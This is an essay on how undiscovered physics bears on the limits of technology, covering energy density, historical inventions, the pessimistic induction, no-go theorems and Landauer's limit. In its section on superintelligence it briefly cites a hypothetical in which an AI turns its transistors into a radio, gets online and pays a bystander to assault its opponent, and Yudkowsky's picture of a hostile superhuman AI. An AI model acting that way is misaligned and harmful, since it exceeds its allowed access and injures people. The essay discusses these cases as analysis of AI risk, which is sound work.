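# Undiscovered physics and the limits of achievable technology

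## Three kinds of limit on technology

Technology uses the laws of nature, and the same laws limit what it can do. Physicists know many of these laws but also know that their list is incomplete. Undiscovered physics might put the limits of technology far above both what people can build now and what the known laws allow. This possibility comes up mostly in arguments about superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Such a system might find laws that people have missed, and build things that would look as strange today as an air conditioner would have looked in the eleventh century.

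Energy makes a convenient test case, because one number covers everything from a petrol engine to a star: how many joules a kilogram of material can yield. (A joule is roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre.)

| Source | Joules per kilogram | Share of the whole mass-energy |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol, burned in air | 4.6 × 10^7 | 0.00000005% |
| Uranium-235, split by fission | 7.7 × 10^13 | 0.09% |
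| Hydrogen, joined by fusion | 3 × 10^14 | 0.3% |
| The entire mass, turned into energy | 9 × 10^16 | 100% |

The first three energies are rounded figures from schoolphysics, a teaching site. The last comes from Einstein's formula E = mc², where c, the speed of light, is 3 × 10^8 metres per second and c² is 9 × 10^16. Petrol is about six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below fission, and fission is another three below the whole mass.

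*Present capability* is what people can build and operate today. For a steady supply of power, that means fission, with a yield well below the figure in the table. An ordinary power reactor gets around 4 × 10^12 joules of heat from a kilogram of fuel before operators have to replace it, because most of the uranium never splits. Bombs also waste fuel. Only about one of the 64 kilograms of uranium in the Hiroshima bomb underwent fission, according to the University of Florida note *ENERGY DENSITY*.

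The *known-physics limit* is the most that any technology could achieve if the laws we now have are correct. For example, the energy released from a kilogram of matter can be no higher than 9 × 10^16 joules. The limit may well be lower, since nobody has a working design for turning a kilogram of ordinary rock entirely into energy. Contact with antimatter would do it, but there is no natural stock of antimatter to mine, and making it takes at least as much energy as it releases. *Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) points out that, in general, physical laws in their usual form can show that a task is impossible, but cannot show that it is possible until somebody has designed a machine that performs it. The known-physics limit therefore lies somewhere between the most that finished designs can achieve and the upper bound set by the laws.

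The *true limit* is the most that any technology could achieve under the actual laws of nature, whatever they are. It would exceed 9 × 10^16 joules if, for example, a kilogram of apparatus could tap a store of energy that present theory does not describe. No evidence points to such a store, but by definition nobody yet has evidence for an unknown law.

Closing the gap between a reactor and the known-physics limit is a matter of engineering and requires no new physical laws. The gap between the known-physics limit and the true limit may be enormous or zero, and only a discovery in fundamental physics could reveal which. These gaps are easy to confuse, because "We have no idea what is possible" can mean either that physicists have not found all the laws or that nobody has worked out what the known laws permit.

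### What counts as known physics

Particle physicists measure energy in electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt, about 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. Making or breaking a chemical bond involves a few electronvolts. Splitting a uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts, and the Large Hadron Collider collides protons at 13.6 trillion.

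These energies explain most of the table. Burning petrol rearranges the outer electrons of atoms and releases a few electronvolts per atom. A nuclear reaction releases millions of electronvolts because it rearranges the protons and neutrons in the nucleus, which are held together by a far stronger force. Nuclear fuel provides about two million times as much energy per kilogram as chemical fuel (Touran 2020). Even so, fission releases only a small fraction of the energy equivalent to the fuel's mass under E = mc². The mass of a single proton or neutron is equivalent to nearly a billion electronvolts, and splitting uranium releases less than a million for each one in the nucleus.

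Two theories make up most of known physics. The Standard Model is the quantum theory of all known particles and every known force except gravity. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, describes gravity as the curving of space and time. Wilczek (2015), in *Physics in 100 Years*, argues for calling the established laws of matter the "Core Theory". Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, uses the name for the Standard Model together with general relativity for weak gravitational fields, such as those of the Earth and the Sun, but not those near a black hole.

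Physicists acknowledge that the Core Theory is incomplete. Dark matter, which astronomers infer from its gravity, does not correspond to any particle in it. Carroll also mentions signs, chiefly from black hole physics, that quantum field theory itself may not be the final framework. Both he and Wilczek nonetheless expect the Core Theory to survive as an account of ordinary matter, whatever physicists add to it. If they are right, any gap between the known-physics limit and the true limit could be hard to exploit with anything made of atoms.

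### A new law can lower the limit

New physics can rule out capabilities that earlier theories allowed, though people tend to expect it to add new ones. Under Newton's mechanics, which set no maximum speed, a rocket with enough fuel could in principle go arbitrarily fast, but relativity limits it to less than the speed of light. Quantum theory ruled out measuring a particle's position and velocity together with unlimited accuracy, which Newton's physics had allowed.

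The energy case is the neatest example of a limit that came down. Under Newton's law, the force between masses M and m at a distance r is GMm/r², where G is a constant. If m falls from far away to a distance r from M, it releases an energy of GMm/r, or GM/r per kilogram, which grows without limit as r shrinks towards zero. With small and dense enough weights, a Newtonian engineer could on paper have extracted any amount of energy from a kilogram. But the formula fails before GM/r reaches c², or 9 × 10^16 joules per kilogram, because gravity that strong needs general relativity. So although the bottom row of the table is far above petrol, it is less than Newtonian physics allowed.

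Nothing in Newton's theory warned its users of this. As Carroll observes, physicists had no way to know in advance where it would break down, or even what sort of circumstance would break it: strong gravity, very weak gravity, high speed or something else. (He argues that modern theories, of the kind called effective field theories, do come with a statement of where they apply.)

Future physics could again change estimates of what technology can achieve. Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that a black hole slowly radiates its mass away, so a small one could in principle convert any matter into energy. Nobody has observed this radiation. If a future theory of gravity rules it out, the maximum energy obtainable from a kilogram of rock might be lower than the known laws now suggest.

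### Forbidden, unsolved and unaffordable

"Impossible" in ordinary speech covers at least three situations, and new physics bears on them differently.

The laws of physics forbid some technologies. The standard example is a perpetual motion machine, which would put out more energy than it took in. Deutsch contrasts two true explanations of why a particular one fails. One is that an axle exerts too little torque, and the other is that the machine would violate the conservation of energy. An inventor who understands only the first explanation will try a better axle. The second rules out every version of the machine, including those nobody has thought of.

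Other things break no known law, but nobody knows how to do them. Halting human ageing is one example. Disorder tends to increase in a closed system, but the body is an open system that takes in food and expels waste and heat, so no known law forbids repairing it indefinitely. Deutsch lists immortality, controlled fusion and machines that assemble objects molecule by molecule among the tasks whose possibility people have disputed. He complains that both sides have relied on intuition instead of deriving their answers from fundamental theory.

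The last group consists of things that people know how to do but that are absurdly expensive. Deutsch's example is turning hydrogen into gold. According to relativity, making a mass M of gold from a smaller mass m of hydrogen takes at least (M − m)c² of energy. A particle accelerator could do it, but would presumably use far more than that minimum. The Large Hadron Collider already makes gold from lead as a by-product, in trillionths of a gram.

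Treating ageing and making gold both fall within the engineering gap. New physics might make either easier, but neither requires it. A perpetual motion machine, however, is impossible unless the physical law that forbids it is wrong.

A limit on technology concerns the tasks that some device could carry out reliably and repeatedly, which is a narrower set than the processes that the laws of motion permit. Those laws permit the parts of a car, jostled by random molecular motion, to assemble themselves into a car, but nobody would call that a technology. *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016) builds on this distinction. Deutsch also counts a task as impossible if the machine for it would work if it existed but could never be built from the materials nature provides.

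### Deutsch's principle and technological maturity

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch uses the distinction between ignorance and impossibility to claim that any physical transformation the laws of nature do not forbid is "achievable, given the right knowledge". *Constructor Theory* contains the argument. Suppose that no law forbids a task, but nobody ever manages it. The obstacle is either a lack of knowledge or wealth, which more of either would remove, or something that would remain no matter what anyone learned. But the statement that such an obstacle must always remain would itself express a law of nature forbidding the task, which contradicts the assumption. The obstacle must therefore be a lack of knowledge or wealth.

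The reasoning is sound, but it establishes less than it seems to. A task is "possible" in this sense if the laws of physics set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a device could perform it or how well the device could keep its ability to perform it again. *Constructor theory of time* (2025) states that a possible task need not ever happen. For example, making a drug counts as possible even if chemists could identify the drug only by a search lasting longer than the stars will burn, because anyone who had the formula could make it. The principle doesn't cover how anyone would find the formula. Deutsch is optimistic on that point. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, whose opposing view the book discusses, suspected that the universe is stranger than people can suppose.

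The principle also refers to all the actual laws, including laws about large-scale behaviour that do not appear in the equations of particle physics, so it describes the true limit. Even if the Core Theory does not prohibit a device, Deutsch's principle does not imply that the device is achievable. Deutsch himself says that the principles he proposes may be false.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a civilisation technologically mature when its capabilities are close to the most that it could feasibly attain. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture: unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, the order of research does not much matter, because a neglected line of work gets easier as instruments and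 general understanding improve, until a tiny effort is enough to finish it.

The conjecture assumes much more than Deutsch's principle because it predicts what will happen. Bostrom names two ways it could be false. A physically possible technology might be too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, as with the drug above, or people might be able to develop it but never do so. He also allows that efforts to develop technology might stop. Maturity has to mean closeness to the true limit, so a civilisation could exhaust everything the Core Theory permits and still be unable to tell whether it had reached maturity.

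Superintelligence matters to both arguments as a source of knowledge, so it matters how capable a system must be to count as one. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* gave an early definition that required an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill of September 2026, has a far lower threshold and counts a system that only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. A system at that level would not obviously be able to find laws that generations of physicists had missed.

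Large claims about superintelligence do not have to involve new laws of physics, though. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the switching speed of transistors already on sale to estimate that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people.

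## The eleventh-century analogy and what history supports

The comparison with the eleventh century is about missing facts rather than speed of thought, though a mind that ran 10,000 times faster than ours would find many things sooner. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses the example of cooling a house. People in the eleventh century might have thought of running cool river water over nearby surfaces. A sketch of an air conditioner would not have seemed like a clever solution to them, because they lacked the facts that explain why it works. Another version compares the tenth century with the twentieth and imagines that someone in the tenth finds the exact blueprint by luck. That person still would not expect the machine to cool anything until they had learned how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

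Arbital uses the example to define *strong cognitive uncontainability*. An agent has this property, relative to some observer, when it knows facts the observer lacks and can use them to form strategies that the observer would not recognise in advance as successful. An agent can be unpredictable without having this property. Nobody could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, without being able to play at least as well, but its opponents knew all the rules and could work out afterwards why they had lost. At noughts and crosses, anyone who knows the basic strategy can force a draw against an opponent of any intelligence. But Arbital adds that the machine playing the game is also a physical object in a complicated world, so it might turn some of its transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch the human player.

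Radio has been ordinary engineering for more than a century, so the human in that story loses to a use of known physics that nobody had considered. The facts an observer lacks could be laws of nature, but they could equally be facts about human psychology or about one particular computer.

Yudkowsky returned to the comparison in a March 2023 article for TIME. His metaphors for humanity facing a hostile superhuman AI included "the 11th century trying to fight the 21st century" and a ten-year-old playing chess against the program Stockfish 15. The child knows all the rules but plays worse. People in the two centuries have much the same brains, so the later century's advantage must come from what people accumulated in between. Little of that would have to be new physics. A Chinese military manual of 1044 already contained recipes for gunpowder, and an army that had rifles and steel artillery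 but knew no physical law later than Newton's would beat any army of that time.

Arthur C. Clarke's third law, "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic", is often cited here. Clarke, a science fiction writer, first published it in 1968 in a letter to the journal *Science*. The law concerns how things look to an observer, which is a poor guide to whether they involve an unknown physical law. The forum post *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* (2025) collects feats by living people that look impossible. For example, the artist Stephen Wiltshire drew a nineteen-foot panorama of New York, with the right number of windows, after twenty minutes in a helicopter. Commenters replied that most of the feats come from long practice in a narrow field, and that perfect memory is ordinary in a computer. Either way, the feats involve no physics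 unknown to the audience.

### The facts missing from the sketch

An air conditioner moves heat from a cool room to the warmer air outside by circulating a refrigerant, a fluid that boils at a convenient temperature. The figures below are for R-134a, which is common in cars.

1. Liquid refrigerant enters a coil of pipe indoors at about 3.5 times atmospheric pressure, where it boils at around 5 °C. The air in the room is warmer than that, so it boils the liquid and loses heat in the process. The eleventh-century observer does not know that a liquid's boiling point depends on pressure, or how much heat boiling absorbs. (Joseph Black measured this for water in the 1760s.)
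2. A compressor squeezes the vapour to about 11.5 times atmospheric pressure, which makes it much hotter. The observer does not know that compressing a gas heats it. The electric motor is a deeper mystery, since it depends on the force between currents and magnets, which physicists discovered in the 1820s.
3. The hot vapour flows through a coil outdoors. At the higher pressure it condenses at around 45 °C, so it can give up heat even to summer air at 35 °C. The observer does not know that condensing returns the heat that boiling took in. Scholars of the time thought of hot and cold as qualities of a substance, and had no concept of a quantity of heat that a machine could carry from one place to another.
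4. The liquid passes through a narrow valve back to the lower pressure. Some of it boils immediately, which cools the rest to 5 °C, and the cycle starts again.

The electric motor is the only part of a refrigerator that uses a force nobody had identified in the eleventh century, and it can be replaced. James Harrison's ice-making machines of the 1850s ran the same cycle on steam power, and a water wheel could in principle turn a compressor too. Anyone with a good pump and a thermometer can find the relation between pressure and temperature in ordinary matter. Harrison did not need the derivation of that relation from the motion of molecules, which physicists worked out later.

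The observer would even have known part of the answer, because people had cooled drinking water in porous clay jars since antiquity. Some of the water seeps through the clay and evaporates, which cools the rest. People still lacked a few measurements, a liquid more volatile than water, and pumps that did not leak.

### The argument in four steps

The analogy becomes an argument about the limits of technology only with some extra assumptions. Set out in full, it runs:

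1. People in the past lacked laws of nature that later technology used.
2. They could not tell what they were missing.
3. We resemble them.
4. So our estimate of the limit of technology is probably too low.

People who find the analogy convincing often defend the claimed resemblance by asking why we should be the first generation to have the true laws of the universe. The question is fair, but "our estimate of the limit" could mean either a guess based on the machines we have or the known-physics limit, and the historical evidence differs for each.

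### How much of the magic came from unknown laws

The opening claim is true of some technologies and false of others. To sort them, we can imagine the best-read scholar possible in 1050, with access to everything written in Arabic, Greek, Latin and Chinese. This scholar knows Archimedes' work on floating bodies and the law of refraction, which Ibn Sahl wrote down in Baghdad around 984. They may also have heard of Bi Sheng, who was printing with movable clay type in the 1040s.

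| Technology | Fundamental law the scholar lacked | What else they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Printing with metal type, 1450s | None | Manufacturing: casting type in bulk, oil-based ink |
| Telescope, 1608 | None | Material and manufacturing: clear glass, accurately ground lenses |
| Steam pump, 1712 | None | Scientific method: measuring the pressure of the air. Manufacturing: large, true cylinders |
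| Hot-air balloon, 1783 | None | Scientific method: trying it out with models |
| Smallpox vaccination, 1796 | None | Scientific method: testing a country belief about cowpox |
| Air conditioner, 1902 | Electromagnetism, for the motor | Material: refrigerants. Scientific method: measuring heat |
| Powered aeroplane, 1903 | Newton's mechanics, in part | Manufacturing: a light engine. Scientific method: wind-tunnel tests |
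| Radio, 1890s | Electromagnetism | Manufacturing: batteries, long lengths of wire |
| Nuclear reactor, 1942 | The nuclear force | Material: uranium and very pure graphite |
| Microchip, 1959 | Quantum mechanics and electromagnetism | Material: extremely pure silicon. Manufacturing: printing circuits with light |

Half the list required no fundamental law that the scholar lacked. Archimedes' principle already implied that a light enough bag of hot air would rise. The Montgolfier brothers, who built the first balloons to carry people, wrongly believed that smoke produced a special lifting gas. Thomas Newcomen's steam pump was working more than a century before anyone formulated the laws of thermodynamics.

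The aeroplane is an intermediate case. Early in the eleventh century, a monk called Eilmer strapped on wings and jumped from the tower of Malmesbury Abbey. According to the chronicler William of Malmesbury, he glided for about 200 metres, broke both legs, and blamed his failure to fit a tail. A tail and a few dozen tests with models would have helped Eilmer more than Newton's laws.

Radio, the nuclear reactor and the microchip did depend on physics unknown in the eleventh century. Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves in the 1880s while testing James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and it is hard to see how anyone could have designed a transistor without quantum theory. The reactor depended on the strong nuclear force, but its builders worked from measurements of how uranium absorbs neutrons, and physicists did not have the modern theory of that force until the 1970s.

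A minority of the ten inventions depend on laws that were unknown in the eleventh century, but the list was hand-picked, and a different one would give a different proportion. The inventions that depend on new laws are also the ones that would have seemed strangest. A scholar of 1050 could have understood a balloon in an afternoon, but not a phone, because it relies on laws that had not yet been discovered.

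Knowing a physical law would not have been enough either. The Long Now Foundation's *How Hard Would It Be to Restart Civilization From Scratch*, drawing on astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell's work, describes a complex invention as a network of technologies that depend on one another. Even a hammer requires a saw to cut the wood for its handle. Someone who sent Maxwell's equations back to 1050 would also have to send wire-drawing, batteries and a lot of mathematics.

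The scientific method is harder to send. Yudkowsky's 2007 thought experiment *Archimedes's Chronophone* describes a telephone to the ancient world that transmits ways of thinking instead of facts. If the caller repeats what modern culture teaches, such as that the Earth goes round the Sun, Archimedes hears what his own culture teaches, that the Sun goes round the Earth. The caller can send him something new only by thinking in a way that is not obvious today. On this view, the eleventh century most lacked a habit of testing accepted beliefs, which would have led people to many of the other things in the table.

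That makes us less like people in the eleventh century, because we have the habit and four centuries of results from it. But Yudkowsky's caller makes progress only by seriously doubting that present scientific practice is the best available, and a better method may exist. It could uncover new laws or unnoticed consequences of the laws we have, and the table suggests that there were always plenty of such consequences to find.

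### Whether people could tell what they were missing

Eleventh-century scholars had good reason to think their physics was incomplete. They knew that lodestones attract iron and that rubbed amber picks up chaff. The Chinese official Shen Kuo, writing around 1088, described a magnetised needle that pointed slightly east of due south. Nobody could explain this, or say what kept the Sun hot, but they also could not have guessed that the force moving the needle would one day run a compressor.

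Later scientists were sometimes overconfident. Several of their statements are now standard examples of this, usually quoted in shortened form, and it matters what each scientist actually claimed.

The French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that astronomers might learn the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the stars but could never study their chemical composition. By 1860 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had shown how to determine it. Each element in a flame gives off its own set of colours, and the same element in the Sun's atmosphere leaves dark lines at the same places in the spectrum of sunlight. Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of these lines two decades before Comte wrote. Comte was wrong about what people could do with a prism, and proving him wrong did not require revising any law of physics.

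A less famous case comes from chemistry. In 1823, Jean Louis Prevost and Jean Baptiste Dumas wrote that their failures to isolate the colouring matter of blood made it almost certain that nobody ever would. Within about forty years, chemists with better technique had isolated the substance, haemoglobin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* records that the physiologist Charles Richet mocked their prediction in 1895.

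Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Newspaper reports differ on the wording of the rest of the sentence. Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at nuclei. Nearly all the protons missed, so the beam used far more energy than the reactions released, and he was right about that method. He knew that nuclei held a great deal of energy, but he did not know that a uranium nucleus split by a neutron releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered the splitting in 1938, and a reactor was running four years later.

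Only one of these statements, Albert Michelson's 1894 speech at the University of Chicago, was about fundamental law. Michelson began by cautioning that it is "never safe to affirm" that no further marvels are in store, though people quote him as announcing the end of physics. But he called it probable that "most of the grand underlying principles have been firmly established", and he credited an unnamed physicist with the remark that future discoveries lie in the sixth decimal place. A blunter line, that there is nothing new to be discovered in physics, is attributed to Lord Kelvin, but nobody has found it in his writings. Even with his caveat, Michelson was badly wrong. Physicists discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron within three years, and developed relativity and quantum mechanics within about thirty.

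Michelson had less excuse than the quotation suggests. Physicists in 1894 could not explain why hot gases emit particular colours, why a glowing poker is red before it is white, or what powers the Sun. In 1887 Michelson and Edward Morley had looked for the Earth's motion through the ether, the supposed medium for light, and not found it. Theory was failing to explain ordinary matter and light. Physicists today also have unsolved problems, such as dark matter, but they know of no comparable failure in the behaviour of a gas or hot iron. Current theories also provide an estimate of where they should stop working, which Michelson's did not.

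Collections of failed predictions are also a biased sample. Clarke's first law holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and examples are easy to find because people repeat funny mistakes. Correct statements of impossibility attract less attention. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines or solutions to three ancient geometry problems: squaring the circle, doubling the cube and trisecting the angle. Mathematicians have since proved all three impossible with ruler and compass, and nobody has built a perpetual motion machine. Some forecasters who reasoned from known laws about what would be possible also did well.

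### Whether present theories will go the way of the old ones

Philosophers of science have argued for decades over whether we resemble our predecessors. Scientific realists hold that our best theories are at least approximately true, including what they say about things nobody can see, such as electrons. *Scientific Realism* (Lyons, 2025) describes this as the default position of many. The main argument for realism is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. If nothing like an electron existed, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that calculations about electrons work so well.

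In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) listed theories that worked well in their day but that scientists now reject. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston theory of burning, the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, and the ethers that were supposed to carry light and electromagnetism. Laudan estimated that for every highly successful past theory whose central terms refer to real things, one could find half a dozen successful theories whose terms do not. Most readers conclude that our own successful theories will probably fail in the same way, an inference philosophers call the *pessimistic induction*.

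Laudan's ratio of six to one is rhetorical and not based on a count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody could count without first deciding what makes two theories distinct and how much success is enough. It also objects that the induction ignores differences in evidence. The evidence for medieval medicine's four humours was far weaker than the evidence for its modern replacement, and an argument that treats them alike makes collecting evidence pointless.

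The miracle argument has its own weakness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* explains with a medical test. Suppose the test never misses a disease but gives a false positive in one healthy person out of ten. If one person in a hundred has the disease, only about 9% of those who test positive are ill. Similarly, a theory's success does not show that it is probably true unless we know what proportion of candidate theories are true, and nobody knows that proportion.

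Realists have mostly responded by defending narrower claims. Henri Poincaré argued at the start of the twentieth century that the relations a theory expresses in its equations survive, while its picture of the underlying things may not. His example was Augustin Fresnel, who calculated how much light a surface reflects by assuming that light is a vibration in the ether. Physicists have since abandoned the ether, but the same equations follow from Maxwell's theory, and engineers still use them to design lens coatings. More recent realists, including Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos, defend the parts of an old theory that produced its successes, and argue that later theories kept those parts.

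The philosopher Kyle Stanford finds this too convenient. Realists use present theory to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts explained its success, so naturally the two lists agree. Psillos answers that historians can work out what produced a past success from the old derivations, without asking which parts survived.

Stanford's version of the historical argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* lists separately as a "new induction", concerns scientists more than theories. He argues that scientists repeatedly settled on the best explanation they could think of, and failed to think of another that the same evidence supported and that their successors would accept. Charles Darwin, for instance, explained heredity by tiny particles that every part of the body sheds and the reproductive organs collect, and he did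 not think of alternatives that later biologists took seriously. This is close to Arbital's point, since the observer's problem with the air conditioner is also that nobody around them has had the relevant idea.

A theory that is wrong about the ether can usually still establish the limits of technology, though, if its equations give the right numbers for the materials and conditions in which a machine will operate. Newton's account of gravity as a force is wrong according to general relativity, but engineers still use it to plan most of a spacecraft's route. Laudan gave many counterexamples to the general claim that new theories contain old ones as limiting cases, but he conceded that scientists do sometimes prove such a relation, mainly in mechanics, which is the kind of science that sets limits on machines. No future theory is likely to reveal a mixture of ordinary chemicals that turns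 lead into gold, because chemists have tested reactions at chemical energies so thoroughly.

One of Laudan's own examples shows a gap in this reply. Late nineteenth-century chemists assumed that matter is neither created nor destroyed. In chemistry this is an excellent approximation. When a kilogram of petrol burns, the products are lighter than the ingredients by about half a microgram, which no balance of the time could have detected. But a chemist who used the law to calculate the most energy that a kilogram of anything could supply would have got an answer millions of times too low, because nuclear energy involves conditions that the tests had missed. An old theory can remain accurate under the conditions where it was tested while useful new effects lie outside them. Whether that could happen again depends on how wide a range of conditions remains untested, and on whether machines can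 reach it.

### Discoveries that ruled things out

The final step of the argument assumes that new laws raise the limit on achievable technology. They have often lowered it, as with the speed limit on rockets and the energy available from falling weights. Physics World calls results that rule things out "no-way physics" and notes that they are dissatisfying in a particular way. The mathematician Edmund Whittaker called them "postulates of impotence".

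The second law of thermodynamics, which grew out of Sadi Carnot's study of steam engines in 1824, includes the fact that heat does not flow from cold to hot unless something else changes. It sets a minimum price for running an air conditioner. To remove an amount of heat Q from a room at temperature T_c and release it outdoors at T_h, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero, the machine needs work of at least

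W = Q (T_h / T_c − 1).

Removing 1,000 joules of heat from a room at 25 °C (298 kelvin) when it is 35 °C (308 kelvin) outside takes at least 34 joules of work. A typical household air conditioner uses around 300, so engineers can improve on it, but no design will get below 34. Before Carnot, nobody had reason to think there was a minimum.

Relativity also put a limit on communication. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, so an engineer could in principle send a message to another star with no delay by shaking a heavy weight while someone there measured the change in its pull. Under relativity, the change travels at the speed of light. The nearest star after the Sun is over four light years away, so a message and its reply would take more than eight years.

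The no-cloning theorem is the most recent of these examples and has the shortest proof. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek published it in 1982, as did Dennis Dieks independently, partly in response to a proposal by Nick Herbert for signalling faster than light with copied photons. Write the two basic states of a photon as |0⟩ and |1⟩. Quantum theory also allows combinations a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a and b are numbers. Suppose that a machine can copy each basic state, so that |0⟩ becomes |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ becomes |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum processes act on each part of a combination separately, so the machine turns a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into

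a|0⟩|0⟩ + b|1⟩|1⟩.

Two genuine copies would instead be

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|0⟩|0⟩ + ab|0⟩|1⟩ + ab|1⟩|0⟩ + b²|1⟩|1⟩.

The machine's output lacks the middle terms, so the results match only if a or b is zero. No machine can reliably copy an unknown quantum state. Earlier physics had set no limit on how accurately any physical state could be copied.

A prohibition can itself be useful. Two people can use photons to share a secret key and detect anyone listening in, because an eavesdropper cannot copy the photons without disturbing them. The theories that introduced prohibitions also led to new capabilities. Relativity rules out instant communication, but it also showed that mass contains energy. Physicists used quantum mechanics, which rules out perfect copying of unknown quantum states, to develop the transistor.

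History therefore strongly supports the claim that people underestimate future technology when they judge by the machines they have. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the limit set by known physics is too low, because past versions of that limit have been revised both up and down.

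## How far present engineering is from the limits of known physics

Today's machines fall short of the limits set by known physics by amounts that vary enormously between quantities. The table compares the best that people have built with the limit for five quantities.

| Quantity | Best today | Known-physics limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing: operations per joule | 10^13 | 3 × 10^19, for ordinary chip logic at room temperature | 3 million |
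| Solar cells: share of sunlight turned into electricity | 47.6% | 93% | 2 |
| Strength: pull a material withstands, in gigapascals | 8 | About 130 | 16 |
| Data density: bits per litre | 10^17 | 10^25 at one bit per atom; 2 × 10^31 at most | 10^8 to 10^14 |
| Spacecraft speed: kilometres per second | 192 | 299,792 | 1,600 |

Solar cells have the least room to improve. Sunlight carries energy in the way that heat from a body at about 5,800 kelvin does, so the second law of thermodynamics limits a solar cell much as it limits an engine. For a cell at temperature T and sunlight at T_s, the most it can convert is

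1 − (4/3)(T/T_s) + (1/3)(T/T_s)⁴,

which comes to 93% when T is 300 kelvin. The record cell, from the Fraunhofer institute for solar energy in Germany, stacks four layers that each absorb a different band of colours, under light concentrated several hundred times. Panels on roofs convert 20 to 25%. Without new physics, nobody will ever get even five times as much electricity from the same roof.

The strongest commercial carbon fibres withstand a tension of about 8 gigapascals. One gigapascal is roughly the pull of a 100-kilogram weight on a thread one square millimetre in cross-section. The bonds between atoms limit a material's strength, and carbon's are among the strongest. A flawless sheet of graphene, which is carbon one atom thick, withstands about 130 gigapascals. Researchers measured this in 2008 by pushing a fine tip through a patch a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, but nobody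 can yet make a flawless graphene cable.

A sixteenfold increase in strength would make a large difference to the "space elevator" that engineers have long discussed, a cable hanging from high orbit down to the equator. The cable has to get thicker with height, because each part supports everything below it. Its cross-section at the thickest point must be at least exp(4.8 × 10^7 ρ/σ) times its cross-section at the ground, where ρ is the material's density in kilograms per cubic metre and σ is its strength in pascals. That factor is about 50,000 for today's best carbon fibre, which is far too large to be practical, but only 2.3 for perfect graphene, which is sixteen times as strong.

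Engineers can now store two terabytes of data on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Storing one bit per atom would be a hundred million times denser. The DNA in living cells already comes close to that density, storing two bits in each pair of chemical letters, or about 2 × 10^24 bits per kilogram.

NASA's Parker Solar Probe, the fastest spacecraft so far, reached 192 kilometres per second in December 2024 by falling towards the Sun. Light travels about 1,600 times faster. For journeys to other stars, Voyager 1 is a fairer comparison because it is leaving the solar system. It travels at 17 kilometres per second, and light is about 18,000 times faster.

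### Landauer's limit

The computing limit depends on how the computer works. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing a bit must produce heat. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The physicist Seth Lloyd explains why this produces heat in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The laws of motion never turn two different states of the world into one, so the information about the bit's old value must go either into another part of the computer or into the random motion of molecules.

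The size of the cost follows in three steps:

1. Entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, is k ln W, where W is the number of states a system could be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Before erasure the bit could be in two states, and afterwards only one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2.
2. The second law says that total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
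3. Releasing heat Q into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. So Q must be at least kT ln 2.

Erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. In 2012 physicists tested the limit by using a laser to push a microscopic glass bead between two positions, which represented 0 and 1. As they erased the bit more slowly, the average heat released fell towards kT ln 2 but not below it.

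Refrigerating a computer does not reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. Erasing a bit at a low temperature T_c releases less heat, kT_c ln 2, but a refrigerator then has to pump that heat, Q, into a room at T_h. The minimum work this takes is W = Q(T_h/T_c − 1), as for an air conditioner. The heat and work add up to kT_h ln 2, the same energy as erasing the bit in the warm room. A computer in deep space, where the surroundings are at about 3 kelvin, could erase bits with about a hundredth of that energy.

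### Forethought's estimate for AI

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses Landauer's limit to estimate how far AI hardware could improve. It is a self-described rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Present chips perform about 10^13 floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of two numbers) per joule. If each operation erases ten bits, Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10^19 per joule, which leaves room for roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement. Forethought expects only about two of these from the present way of making chips.

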